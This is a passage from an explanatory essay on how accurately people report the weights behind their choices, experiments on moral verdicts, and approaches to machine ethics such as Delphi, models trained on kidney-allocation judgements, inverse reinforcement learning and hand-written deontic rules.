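*Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) describes older studies in which researchers compared how much people said each feature had counted with weights estimated from their judgements by linear regression. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, object that researchers doing this kind of work assumed everyone adds up all the features and picks the option with the best total. Many people take shortcuts.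 If a man chooses flats by rent alone and says so, researchers who assume he weighs everything may count his true report as a mistake. The older samples were also mostly small groups of undergraduates, and nothing depended on their choices.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes. Two of these used imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third used real films, and participants later had to watch the trailer for one of their chosen films. After making their choices, participants reported how much each attribute had mattered to them and what method they had used to choose.

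The researchers then worked out the weights and method from the choices themselves. Suppose a woman gives home size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. On a scale from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.4 and 0.9. The totals are

A: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.715

B: 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.48

so she will probably choose A. If she counted the two attributes equally, the totals would be 1.1 and 1.3, and she would probably choose B. A single choice reveals little, since someone who looked only at size would also choose A. Over 100 choices, however, different weights and methods lead to different patterns.

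The analysis allowed for three shortcuts: using only one attribute, counting every relevant attribute equally, and considering which option is better on each attribute but ignoring how much better. Some of these can be combined, making six possible methods including the full calculation. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full calculation. The table compares people's reports with the results of the analysis. A correlation of 1 would mean that a person's reported weights rose and fell exactly in step with the fitted ones.

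| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the home studies used a single attribute, so they only had to remember which one to report how they decided. Excluding these participants lowers the correlations only slightly, so the easy cases don't explain the result.

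The figures for method are less impressive than they look, because the six methods were not equally common. Picking a method at random would be right one time in six, but always claiming to have done the full calculation would have been right about 40% of the time across the studies. People did know something about their methods, since those who used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who didn't.

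Morris and colleagues also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. They predicted that 36% of people would be right about the method, almost exactly the true figure. People therefore reported their weights much more accurately than the experts expected, but were no better than expected at reporting their method.

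### Comparing people with their observers

A woman who has just chosen the larger home 90 times out of 100 could notice the pattern and accurately report that she cares about size, without any introspection. To test whether participants' reports could come from this kind of inference, Morris and colleagues paired each of 421 new participants with someone from the first home study or the film study. These observers saw the same pairs of options, learned which one the other person had chosen, and pressed the same button. They then answered the same questions about that person's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned more for accurate answers.

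The people who had made the choices still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers' at about 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers were also more likely to name the whole method correctly. Observers did well enough on homes that inference could explain much of the choosers' accuracy there, but it can't easily explain the remaining gap.

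The gap could still come from private knowledge other than introspection. A man who grew up beside a motorway may know that he hates traffic, and could report giving it a high weight without having observed his own decisions. Morris and colleagues found that observers who resembled their partners demographically were no more accurate, and that people with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report their weights any more accurately. Neither finding rules out personal knowledge like the man's. The researchers suggest influencing people's choices in ways they could not predict, such as with subtle visual cues, and then testing whether they can report the change.

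People may also have remembered a plan. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to describe it later. Someone who decided early on to go by size could recall that decision, which an onlooker would not know about. A reader who recoils from the push in the footbridge case has probably made no such plan. Even a sceptic could accept accurate reports of a remembered plan. Chater, in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, argues that the mind invents beliefs and desires on the spot instead of storing them. But a preference for large homes that someone invents on the first trial can guide the next 99, and the person can remember it.

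The length of the task may also have made people's strategies easier to report. Cash and Oppenheimer criticise the older studies because making more than 100 judgements is tiring and encourages people to rely on one feature. The same criticism applies to the newer experiments, and relying on one feature is easier to report than weighing several. Cash and Oppenheimer designed a shorter test, in which people make 14 choices among three homes with six attributes. They found that people who did better on the test were more satisfied with their choices.

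Accuracy also varied greatly between individuals, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People's questionnaire ratings of their own self-insight did not predict their accuracy, so someone who feels sure of their motives will not necessarily report them more accurately.

### From homes to moral choices

There appears to be no published test of this method on moral dilemmas. The closest studies concern generosity. Carlson, Yu and Crockett, in *Bridging self-report and choice modelling to investigate the accuracy of self-inferred preferences*, had people make 52 choices between money for themselves and money for a charity. The difference in value between the options was

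ΔV = s − αc

where s is the amount for the person, c is the amount for the charity, and α is the weight the person gives to the charity's gain. Someone with an α of 0.5 would be indifferent between $5 for themselves and $10 for the charity. People also made 52 choices between two kinds of gift card for themselves. Their reported preferences closely matched the ones estimated from their choices, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.90 across both tasks. Some participants had reported their preferences before making any choices, and they were about as accurate, so they can't have inferred them from those choices.

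*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* (2023) describes five larger experiments with 2,191 people in total. Participants' reports of how much they wanted different outcomes were more accurate than observers' guesses, and when the experimenters shifted participants' preferences, the reports changed to match. So Maier and colleagues' participants might have reported their new preferences correctly even though they did not notice the change.

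The same experiments found that people whose motives did not match their own standards tended to misreport how much they wanted to help others. This bias may matter more for moral judgements than for choices about homes. Morris and colleagues likewise warn that in social choices, people may prefer not to know about their biases or not to admit them.

People also have some sense of how close a moral choice was. In *Confidence in Moral Decision-Making* (2024), Schooler, Okhan and colleagues asked 240 people to make hypothetical choices between profit for themselves and physical pain for themselves or someone else. Another 369 people made similar choices involving real gains and losses of money. Both groups rated their confidence after each choice. People were more confident when the two options were further apart in value, as estimated by a model of their own choices.

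*TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ*, a brain-stimulation experiment, found that confidence also depends on the type of case. Average confidence was 5.65 for non-moral decisions, 5.10 for impersonal moral dilemmas and 4.78 for personal ones, the category that usually includes the footbridge case. Lower confidence makes sense if a strong aversion to the act nearly cancels out the value of the lives saved.

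But confidence depends on more than how close the choice was. Schooler and colleagues found that when people made the more blameworthy choice, harming someone else for their own benefit, a larger profit raised their confidence less and a greater harm lowered it more. They may have considered how the choice would look as well as how much they preferred it. People can also sense that a decision was close without knowing which features made it so.

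### Whether reasons can cause verdicts

If people only invent reasons after reaching a verdict, asking them to think about reasons beforehand should make no difference. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, tested this in three experiments with 917 people. Some participants had to think of reasons to justify their answers before giving them, and the others had to answer by intuition. Everyone judged four versions of 12 scenarios, or 48 dilemmas in all. The versions differed in whether a moral norm prohibited or required the act, and in whether acting would do more good than harm.

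The four versions let the researchers separate three influences that an ordinary trolley problem mixes together. Their model assumes that a person follows the consequences with probability C. If not, the person follows the norm with probability N. If the person follows neither, they prefer doing nothing with probability I.

Participants who thought about reasons had a higher N in every experiment (0.49 versus 0.40 in the first, 0.62 versus 0.56 in the second and 0.67 versus 0.61 in the third). The third experiment also included people who thought about their intuitions instead, and their N was 0.59. The groups spent similar amounts of time on the dilemmas, so extra thinking time doesn't explain the difference. Thinking about reasons had no consistent effect on C, although on Greene's theory reflection should make people pay more attention to consequences.

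In a trolley-type case, where the norm prohibits an act that would do more good than harm, the model gives the probability of approving as

C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With the pooled estimates of C = 0.26 and I = 0.54, raising N from 0.56 to 0.61 lowers the probability from 41% to 39%. Participants' actual answers changed by about the same amount, and the change was not statistically significant. A researcher who used only trolley problems could easily have concluded that thinking about reasons has no effect. Across all four versions, the gap in approval between acts that a norm required and acts that a norm prohibited grew from 41 to 45 percentage points, still a modest effect.

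Ng and colleagues conclude that reasons can help cause moral verdicts. This is plausible, but they did not measure what participants were thinking. They also told only the reasons group that they would have to explain some of their answers. People tend to approve of those who follow moral norms, so participants who expected to explain themselves may have moved towards a safe answer without any particular reason persuading them. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. An experiment that told everyone they would have to explain some answers, but asked only some people to think about reasons, would help separate the two explanations.

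Reasons seem to have less influence once people have made up their minds. In earlier experiments cited by Ng and colleagues, people judged a dilemma, then evaluated reasons for or against their answer, and rarely changed it. Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgements at different times and found that reasons could not easily explain the changes. This fits social intuitionism better, though people may forget the reasons that changed their minds.

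If a reason helps to cause a verdict, the person who had it in mind is well placed to report it. But asking people for reasons before they judge can change the verdict, so researchers who do this may be studying a different process from the one people use when nobody asks.

### A hypothesis that fits both sets of results

In the experiments on homes, people accurately report the weight they give each feature, yet most people cannot explain their verdicts when two cases differ only in whether harm is used as a means. Both results would make sense if people can report how much a named feature mattered to them but cannot observe how their minds construct features that nobody has named. No experiment has directly tested this hypothesis.

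In the home studies, the word "size" appeared in a table beside its value. A trolley story doesn't label the man's body as a means, so the reader has to infer that it is one. If the reader does this unconsciously, they may feel that one act is worse without knowing which feature made it seem worse. Physical contact is easier to report because the push appears in the story. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of attributes that are presented less explicitly.

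Sackris and Dale argue that facts about the person judging and the context of the decision affect moral verdicts in ways that show how little insight people have. Such facts would not appear on a list of the features of a case. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* (Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues, 2025) tested 727 people on 11 biases, such as the effect of an irrelevant number on an estimate. People's reports of how much each bias had affected them correlated with its real effect at only 0.3 to 0.45. This correlation is lower than the one for the attributes of homes, although the measures differ and the researchers asked about each bias explicitly.

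However, participants in the experiments on moral principles also judged far fewer cases than those in the experiments on homes, were not told to watch how they decided, and had to explain their judgements without a list to choose from. They may have known that the man's role mattered but not thought to mention it. People may also have less access to how they make moral judgements of any kind.

An experiment could separate these explanations by using trolley cases that vary five features: how many people the act saves, whether the agent touches the victim, whether the harm is a means, whether the victim is young or old, and whether the victim ignored a warning. Two values per feature would give 32 combinations. Each participant could judge every combination three times, with different names and settings, giving 96 verdicts from which to estimate how much weight that participant gives each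 feature.

Half the participants would read ordinary stories, and the other half would see the same facts in a table with a row stating whether the rescue depends on hitting the victim. Afterwards, some people in each group would explain in their own words what affected their verdicts, and others would rate the importance of each feature on a list. The table below shows how accurately people should report how much weight they gave to harm as a means under each of three explanations.

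| Explanation | Features in a table, rated from a list | Story, rated from a list | Story, explained in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can report the weight only if they knew the feature's name while judging | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |
| People can report the weight once someone names the feature | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |
| People can't report moral weights | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

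The first two rows are versions of the hypothesis. Under both, people who read the stories and explain their verdicts in their own words should report physical contact more accurately than harm as a means, even when the two features have equal fitted weights. If they report both features equally well, the hypothesis is wrong.

The experiment would need observers, because anyone who reads the list could guess that harm as a means is supposed to matter. It would also need to check that people can identify which harms are means, since otherwise a poor report might only show that they misunderstood the question. Finally, the researchers would have to compare the two groups' fitted weights. A table row that points out the victim's role might make people care about it more, and then an accurate report from that group would describe a different way of judging from the one people use when they read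 a story.

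## Machines trained on human verdicts

If people can't reliably say which rules they follow, an engineer who wants to reproduce their moral judgement can instead collect their verdicts on many cases and use a learning algorithm to find the pattern. This is the bottom-up approach to machine ethics, as opposed to a top-down approach, which starts from stated principles.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trace the idea to a "decision procedure for ethics" that John Rawls proposed in 1951. Rawls imagined showing many cases to many people and looking for patterns in their judgements. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for learning from examples. First, rules are brittle. "Don't lie" and "don't hurt the people you love" conflict whenever someone considers a kind lie, and neither rule settles which should take priority.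 Second, engineers who write rules have to decide which principles matter. Learning from many other people's verdicts depends less on the engineers' own moral views, though they still have to choose the cases and the people.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) describes how the method could work. Perhaps 1,000 people would each describe 100 moral problems in their own words, mark which option was wrong, and judge 100 problems written by others. An algorithm would learn from 90% of the scenarios, and researchers would test it on the rest. This takes a lot of data, because the algorithm starts with no information about which features matter and has to process every word, even "a" and "the". The algorithm would also predict which acts people condemn without showing why. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore prefer to begin with a list of features that people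 consider morally relevant.

### The Moral Machine and the first Delphi

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, asked people which group a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid hitting one. In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff explain that the experiment varied nine priorities, which produced millions of possible scenarios. The researchers could cover so many only because the website went viral and millions of people took part.

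Other researchers used the answers to train models that predict what a person or group would choose. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) write in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* that these models generally calculate a weighted sum of each option's features, as Morris and colleagues did for homes, and predict that the person will choose the option with the higher total.

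What such a model learns depends on the question and who answers it. Participants in the Moral Machine judged what the car should do. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that people may answer differently if they imagine themselves as passengers, as other road users, or behind a veil of ignorance. They also report that experts from the car industry prefer saving passengers more strongly than the public does.

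Delphi was more ambitious because it accepted almost any situation a user could describe in a short phrase. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) explains that Delphi's creators trained a language model on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. They took the judgements from existing datasets, where paid online workers had supplied them. Users soon found absurd verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", $15 million okay and $15 billion "wasteful". Users also got it to produce racist and sexist statements, and within days the website carried a disclaimer.

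*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the original Delphi paper, objects that Delphi's training data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's output for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", and for drinking coffee as a Mormon it was "you shouldn't". Jiang and colleagues defend the mixture by citing psychologists who deny any coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. Those psychologists may be right, but the soy allergy case involves neither. A label such as "bad" can mean that an act is imprudent, rude or wrong, and people do not use the same information to judge all three. In Cushman's welding experiment, even judgements of wrongness and blame depended on different facts.

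### What Delphi achieved by 2025

The 2025 paper reports that Delphi matched the workers' labels on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training. Without any examples to learn from, GPT-3 matched 60.2% and GPT-4 79.5%. Delphi could also respond to small changes in a description. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

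The comparison somewhat overstates Delphi's advantage. When Jiang and colleagues showed GPT-3 some examples, its score rose from 60.2% to 82.8%. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on fewer than 2,000 examples, 0.1% of the total. A few examples are unlikely to teach a system much about morality that it had not already learned from ordinary text, so they probably helped mainly by showing how the workers sorted and phrased their verdicts. By 2026, newer models had also replaced all the GPT models in the comparison.

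The test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the 92.8% score measures success on fairly familiar cases. It also measures agreement with particular people, most of them white, educated and living in the United States. Delphi made some basic errors outside the test. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the researchers themselves said it struggled with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

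### Biases stronger than people's

An average rate of agreement doesn't show whether a system's errors all go in the same direction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set a person's own interest against the common good, and others set costs and benefits against a moral rule. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which either gave advice or answered as if they were participants.

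The models were more altruistic than people in the first kind of dilemma. In the second kind they showed a stronger omission bias, meaning that they usually favoured doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues found the same bias in a preregistered second study with 490 people. They also found that the models, except for GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people did not share. For example, a model with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether a doctor should stop a treatment and when asked whether she should continue it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that both biases were also strong in more everyday dilemmas, where people did not show them.

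The human verdicts did not depend on the wording in this way, so a system that answers "no" to both versions of the question isn't following a slightly inaccurate copy of the human procedure. These results show that a system can give many human-like verdicts while responding to a feature that people ignore, though the models date from 2023 and 2024 and newer ones may behave differently.

Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine language models for a different kind of bias. Over 50,400 trials, they gave the models dilemmas in which people's protected attributes, such as race or sex, varied. Every model favoured some groups over others, and which groups it favoured depended on the model and the dilemma. That is worrying in itself, but without human verdicts on the same dilemmas, we can't tell whether the models are more biased than people.

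Language models also handle uncertainty differently from people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Further training on human decisions improved agreement and made the models more likely to be undecided, but they were still often undecided about the wrong cases. The paper suggests training models to match the whole distribution of human choices. If 60% of people choose one patient and 40% the other, a model that always picks the majority's choice gives no sign that people disagreed.

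### People who reverse their own verdicts

Training a machine on someone's verdicts makes sense only if the person would give roughly the same verdicts again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this with decisions about kidney allocation. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

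The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people. People made their usual choice at least 99% of the time on three pairs of patients where almost everyone agreed, but only 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. They also differed in weight and in how much they would be able to work. People chose the first patient 53% of the time. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

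Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Participants had to confirm every choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice on the pair just described, and 9.1 seconds otherwise. They were also less consistent when the two patients had similar scores under the weights fitted to their other choices, as one would expect if these were close calls.

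This puts a limit on how accurate any machine can be. If a woman chooses the first patient 86% of the time, a program that gives one fixed answer to that pair can match at most 86% of her choices. A survey that asks her once has a 14% chance of recording the answer she usually rejects. Two such surveys would contradict each other

2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%

of the time, assuming her answers are independent.

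Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement arose because 60 choices are too few to learn from. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated participants who applied fixed rules perfectly, and found that two models of the same simulated participant agreed on 89% of pairs. So limited data could explain roughly half the disagreement for real people, and inconsistent judgement the rest. Models of two different people agreed on 73%, not much less than two models of one person, although the models of different people were trained on every session.

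In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. People departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Models trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. For the least stable group, the models also tended to become less accurate as people answered more questions after the training data ended.

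People sometimes reverse a verdict by mistake and sometimes because they have changed their minds, and a machine should presumably copy only the changes of mind. In this experiment, many of the more consistent people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their early verdicts are the better guide, or they may have worked out what they thought mattered, in which case their later verdicts are better. Both explanations predict the same choices. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a basic limit on learning from choices, and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

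### What interviews add

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues did collect reasons, by interviewing 20 people in the United States while they made kidney allocation decisions. Many of the explanations do not fit a weighted sum. One participant counted dependents only as "some" or "none", reasoning that the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did.

Suppose someone treats a first child as equivalent to six extra years of life and a second child as adding nothing. A weighted sum has to give every child the same weight, perhaps a compromise of three years.

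| Choice | The person | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A parent of one, or a childless patient who would gain 5 more years | Chooses the parent, since 6 is more than 5 | Chooses the childless patient, since 3 is less than 5 |
| A parent of two, or a parent of one who would gain 2 more years | Chooses the parent of one, since 0 is less than 2 | Chooses the parent of two, since 3 is more than 2 |

No other weight would get both choices right, because the first requires a weight above five and the second requires one below two.

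Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or similar adjustments. Some ignored time on the waiting list until it approached five years, having heard that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Others ignored small differences, or counted children only if the patient was young. In hard cases, some relied on a single feature and others gave each patient points. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

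People could also give a feature the same weight for different reasons. Some participants thought past drinking mattered because it predicted whether a patient would take care of the new kidney. Others thought a patient who drank was partly to blame for needing one. Both groups would rank a heavy drinker lower, so a model might learn the same weight for each. But they could disagree about a patient who had since been successfully treated for alcoholism, and the model could not distinguish the two groups.

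These self-reports come from a small sample and may be unreliable. People often misreport how they choose, as in the experiments on homes and films, and asking for reasons can change a verdict. Still, the interviews are a useful source of hypotheses, because an engineer can check a reported threshold against the person's choices. She could also train a neural network, which can learn thresholds that nobody has specified. But a network would need more data than a weighted sum, and those data are harder to use when people keep reversing their verdicts. Keswani and colleagues add that a network's workings are hard to interpret and probably unlike a person's, which they think would make people trust it less.

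### Two rules that fit the same verdicts

More data is no help if all of it concerns the wrong cases. Suppose that an engineer collects a million people's verdicts on the switch and footbridge cases, and that everyone permits the switch and condemns the push. Two simple rules fit all of them: "no harm as a means" and "no harm by pushing". Each verdict is as likely under one rule as under the other, so it favours neither. After a million verdicts the evidence is still

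1 × 1 × 1 × … = 1

to one, and any preference the machine has for one of the rules must come from how the engineer built it.

The rules lead to different verdicts on the trapdoor version of the footbridge case, where the man's body still stops the trolley but nobody pushes him. Joshua Greene and colleagues compared versions of the case in *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), with different people judging each one. Pushing the man by hand was approved by 31%, and pushing him with a pole by 33%. When the bystander used a switch to open a trapdoor, 63% approved if the switch was far away and 59% if it was on the footbridge near the man. Touching him or standing near him therefore made little difference. Approval depended on personal force, meaning force that the bystander's own muscles apply to the victim.

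If everyone followed "no harm as a means", the trapdoor would be as unpopular as the push. If everyone followed "no harm by pushing", it should be about as popular as the ordinary switch, which 81% to 89% of people approved of in the surveys described earlier. The real figure lies in between. Perhaps 37% of people condemn any use of the man as a means, another 32% condemn only the push, and 31% accept both. Or perhaps everyone dislikes both using the man and pushing him to some degree, and many find the trapdoor a close call. The totals fit both explanations, so a researcher would need several verdicts from each person to tell which is right, preferably with the same cases judged on more than one day.

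Another case complicates both rules. The bystander has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will divert the trolley, and he knows he will knock a man off to his death on the way. He uses personal force, but the man's fall does not help save the five.

| Case | Harm as a means | Personal force | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary switch | No | No | 81–89% |
| Knocking a man off on the way to a switch | No | Yes | 81% |
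| Trapdoor, with a distant switch | Yes | No | 63% |
| Push | Yes | Yes | 31% |

Greene and colleagues concluded that personal force matters only when the harm is a means. A weighted sum of the two factors would miss this interaction. If approval of the ordinary switch is about 85%, using the man as a means lowers it by 22 points and personal force lowers it by 4. Adding the two effects predicts 59% approval for the push, almost twice the real figure. The calculation is rough because the figures for the ordinary switch come from other studies, but no value in their range would make the prediction match.

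People who shove someone usually mean to make contact with them, so pushing and harming as a means tend to occur together. A large collection of everyday verdicts may therefore contain few cases where one occurs without the other. Researchers can look for such cases deliberately, as Greene and colleagues did, but first they have to suspect which features matter. Theories of moral judgement can suggest those features, which makes them useful even to an engineer who doesn't plan to prompt a model with one.

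### Separating what people value from how they err

Better-chosen cases can distinguish "no harm as a means" from "no harm by pushing", but not a person's values from their mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a result about this second problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine estimates what someone wants from what they do.

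Armstrong and Mindermann divide whatever produces a person's behaviour into two parts. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person values it. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

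Suppose that a doctor always gives the kidney to the patient who has waited longer. Each row of this table explains everything she does.

| Value of choosing the longer wait | Value of choosing the shorter wait | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher value |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower value |
| 0 | 0 | Takes the longer wait, whatever its value |

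In the first row she pursues her goal perfectly. In the second she has the opposite goal and always makes the worst choice for achieving it. In the third she doesn't care what happens. Watching her make a thousand more decisions would not show which row is correct, because all three predict the same decisions. The proof holds even if the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

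When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The second row needs only two more minus signs than the first, so it is almost as simple. A realistic account of a person may be more complicated than any of these rows. For example, people will pay more for something after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and a full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for wine and for chocolate. Choosing the simplest account would then mean choosing one on which she makes no mistakes, or has no values. The proof depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic accounts are complicated rests on informal argument, but both steps are plausible.

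The mistake could lead to a large loss if a machine acts on what it has inferred. Whatever the machine does, at least one reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss half the worst possible loss.

To break the tie, someone has to make an assumption about the mind that the behaviour does not supply. A common one is that people are noisily rational, so that they choose an option with a probability proportional to

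e^(βR)

where R is the option's value and β measures how reliably the person chooses what they value. If β is 2, the doctor in the first row chooses the longer wait 88% of the time. Reversing the signs of both β and R gives the same 88%. Assuming that β is positive rules out the reversed version, and hardly anyone would object to that.

However, this assumption treats every error as random. If someone consistently condemns harmful acts more than harmful omissions, a model that assumes noisy rationality will count the whole difference as part of their values, even though some of it may be a bias they would disown. Separating values from biases requires further assumptions, for example that verdicts given late at night are less reliable, or that people are usually right when they call one of their own verdicts a mistake. Earlier researchers inferred people's preferences together with particular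 biases, such as short-sightedness, but they had to decide beforehand which biases to look for.

A theory of moral judgement can supply more specific assumptions. If Cushman is right, a person may condemn a harmless push because of a stored dislike of pushing, even though they expect no harm from it. Under the contractualist account of Levine and colleagues, a person may apply a useful rule to a case it was not made for. An engineer could use either theory to identify which process produced a verdict, but this would not establish that the verdict was an error, since a person might think about the stored dislike and stand by it.

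Armstrong and Mindermann note that people constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. But the agreement is limited. Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

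The result has little practical bearing on systems such as Delphi, which predict verdicts and don't need to divide them into values and errors. Asking for verdicts instead of watching behaviour also builds in the sensible assumption that people who call an act wrong generally disapprove of it. Designers can also dismiss the idea that a doctor is trying to do the opposite of everything she does. Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair", because a few modest assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data.

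The smaller ambiguities are harder to dismiss. Armstrong and Mindermann explain that engineers want a reward function, rather than just a copy of someone's behaviour, when a machine has to do better than people or work in new conditions. A program that predicts how a hospital committee will allocate kidneys can reproduce the committee's reluctance to take an active decision without anyone asking where that reluctance comes from. If the hospital wants the program to correct the committee's biases, or to advise on a disease that no committee has faced, someone has to decide whether the reluctance is a value or a mistake.

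## Machines given an explicit moral procedure

An engineer can also write the steps of a moral judgement into a program, instead of leaving a learning algorithm to find a pattern in verdicts. The philosopher James Moor called machines "explicit ethical agents" if their moral premises appear directly in their programming or reasoning. Anyone with access to the program can inspect those premises, but inspecting them doesn't always show which moral theory the machine follows. For *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 ethical machines, two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the systems by ethical theory. After several rounds, they still disagreed about four of the papers.

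### Rules written by hand

Deontic logic is a logic of obligation and permission. It adds operators to ordinary logic, such as O for "it is obligatory that", so that a program can derive what someone may do from a set of stated duties. An act is permissible (P) if there is no obligation to refrain from it, and forbidden (F) if there is:

P(a) = ¬O(¬a)

F(a) = O(¬a)

where ¬ means "not".

In 2005, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed controlling robots with a logic of this kind. Engineers would write an ethical code as formulas, and a robot would act only if a program could prove from these formulas that the act was permissible. A proof is a stronger guarantee than a high score on a test, because it holds for every situation that fits the formulas. But somebody has to make sure the formulas describe the situation correctly.

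Mikhail's definition of battery shows how hard this can be. A simplified version is

contact ∧ harm ∧ ¬consent ∧ ¬privilege → F(act)

where ∧ means "and". For the footbridge case, a programmer enters that the bystander touches the man, that this harms him, that he doesn't consent, and that the bystander has no legal privilege. The program then derives that the push is forbidden.

The story, however, mentions neither consent nor privilege. A programmer who enters only what the story states supplies two of the four conditions, so the rule doesn't apply. If the program also treats whatever isn't forbidden as permitted, it will permit the push. The programmer could make the program assume that nobody has consented unless the story says so. It would then forbid the push, but it would also forbid a surgeon from cutting into an unconscious crash victim. An exception for emergencies would allow the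 surgery, but somebody would have to specify which situations are emergencies.

Moral grammars can also be written as programs, and Swartz presents one for trolley problems in *Silicon at the Switch*. Once a program has an act tree, it can easily check the tree for prohibited acts. Constructing the tree from a paragraph of English is much harder, and before language models the programmer usually did this. In the loop case, a programmer who enters the collision in the tree as a means has in effect already decided the verdict.

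### Inferring a rule from experts' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted machines to use principles that experts follow but have never stated. They used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule to fit a set of examples. Each example was a choice between two actions, with scores for how far each action satisfied or violated certain duties and ethicists' verdict on which action was right.

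Suppose a patient refuses treatment, and a care robot can either accept her refusal or try again to change her mind. The relevant duties are to prevent harm and to respect her choice. Let ΔH be how much better trying again would prevent harm than accepting would, and ΔA how much better it would respect her choice. ΔA is negative because trying again puts pressure on her. Experts have judged three cases.

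| Case | ΔH | ΔA | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of a false belief about it | 3 | −1 | Try again |
| She refuses a mild painkiller because of a false belief about it | 1 | −1 | Accept |
| She refuses life-saving surgery after careful thought | 3 | −3 | Accept |

The program starts with the most general rule, "always try again", which gets the painkiller and the surgery wrong. Requiring ΔH to be at least 2 excludes the painkiller, and requiring ΔA to be at least −2 excludes the surgery. The resulting rule fits all three verdicts:

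try again if ΔH ≥ 2 and ΔA ≥ −2

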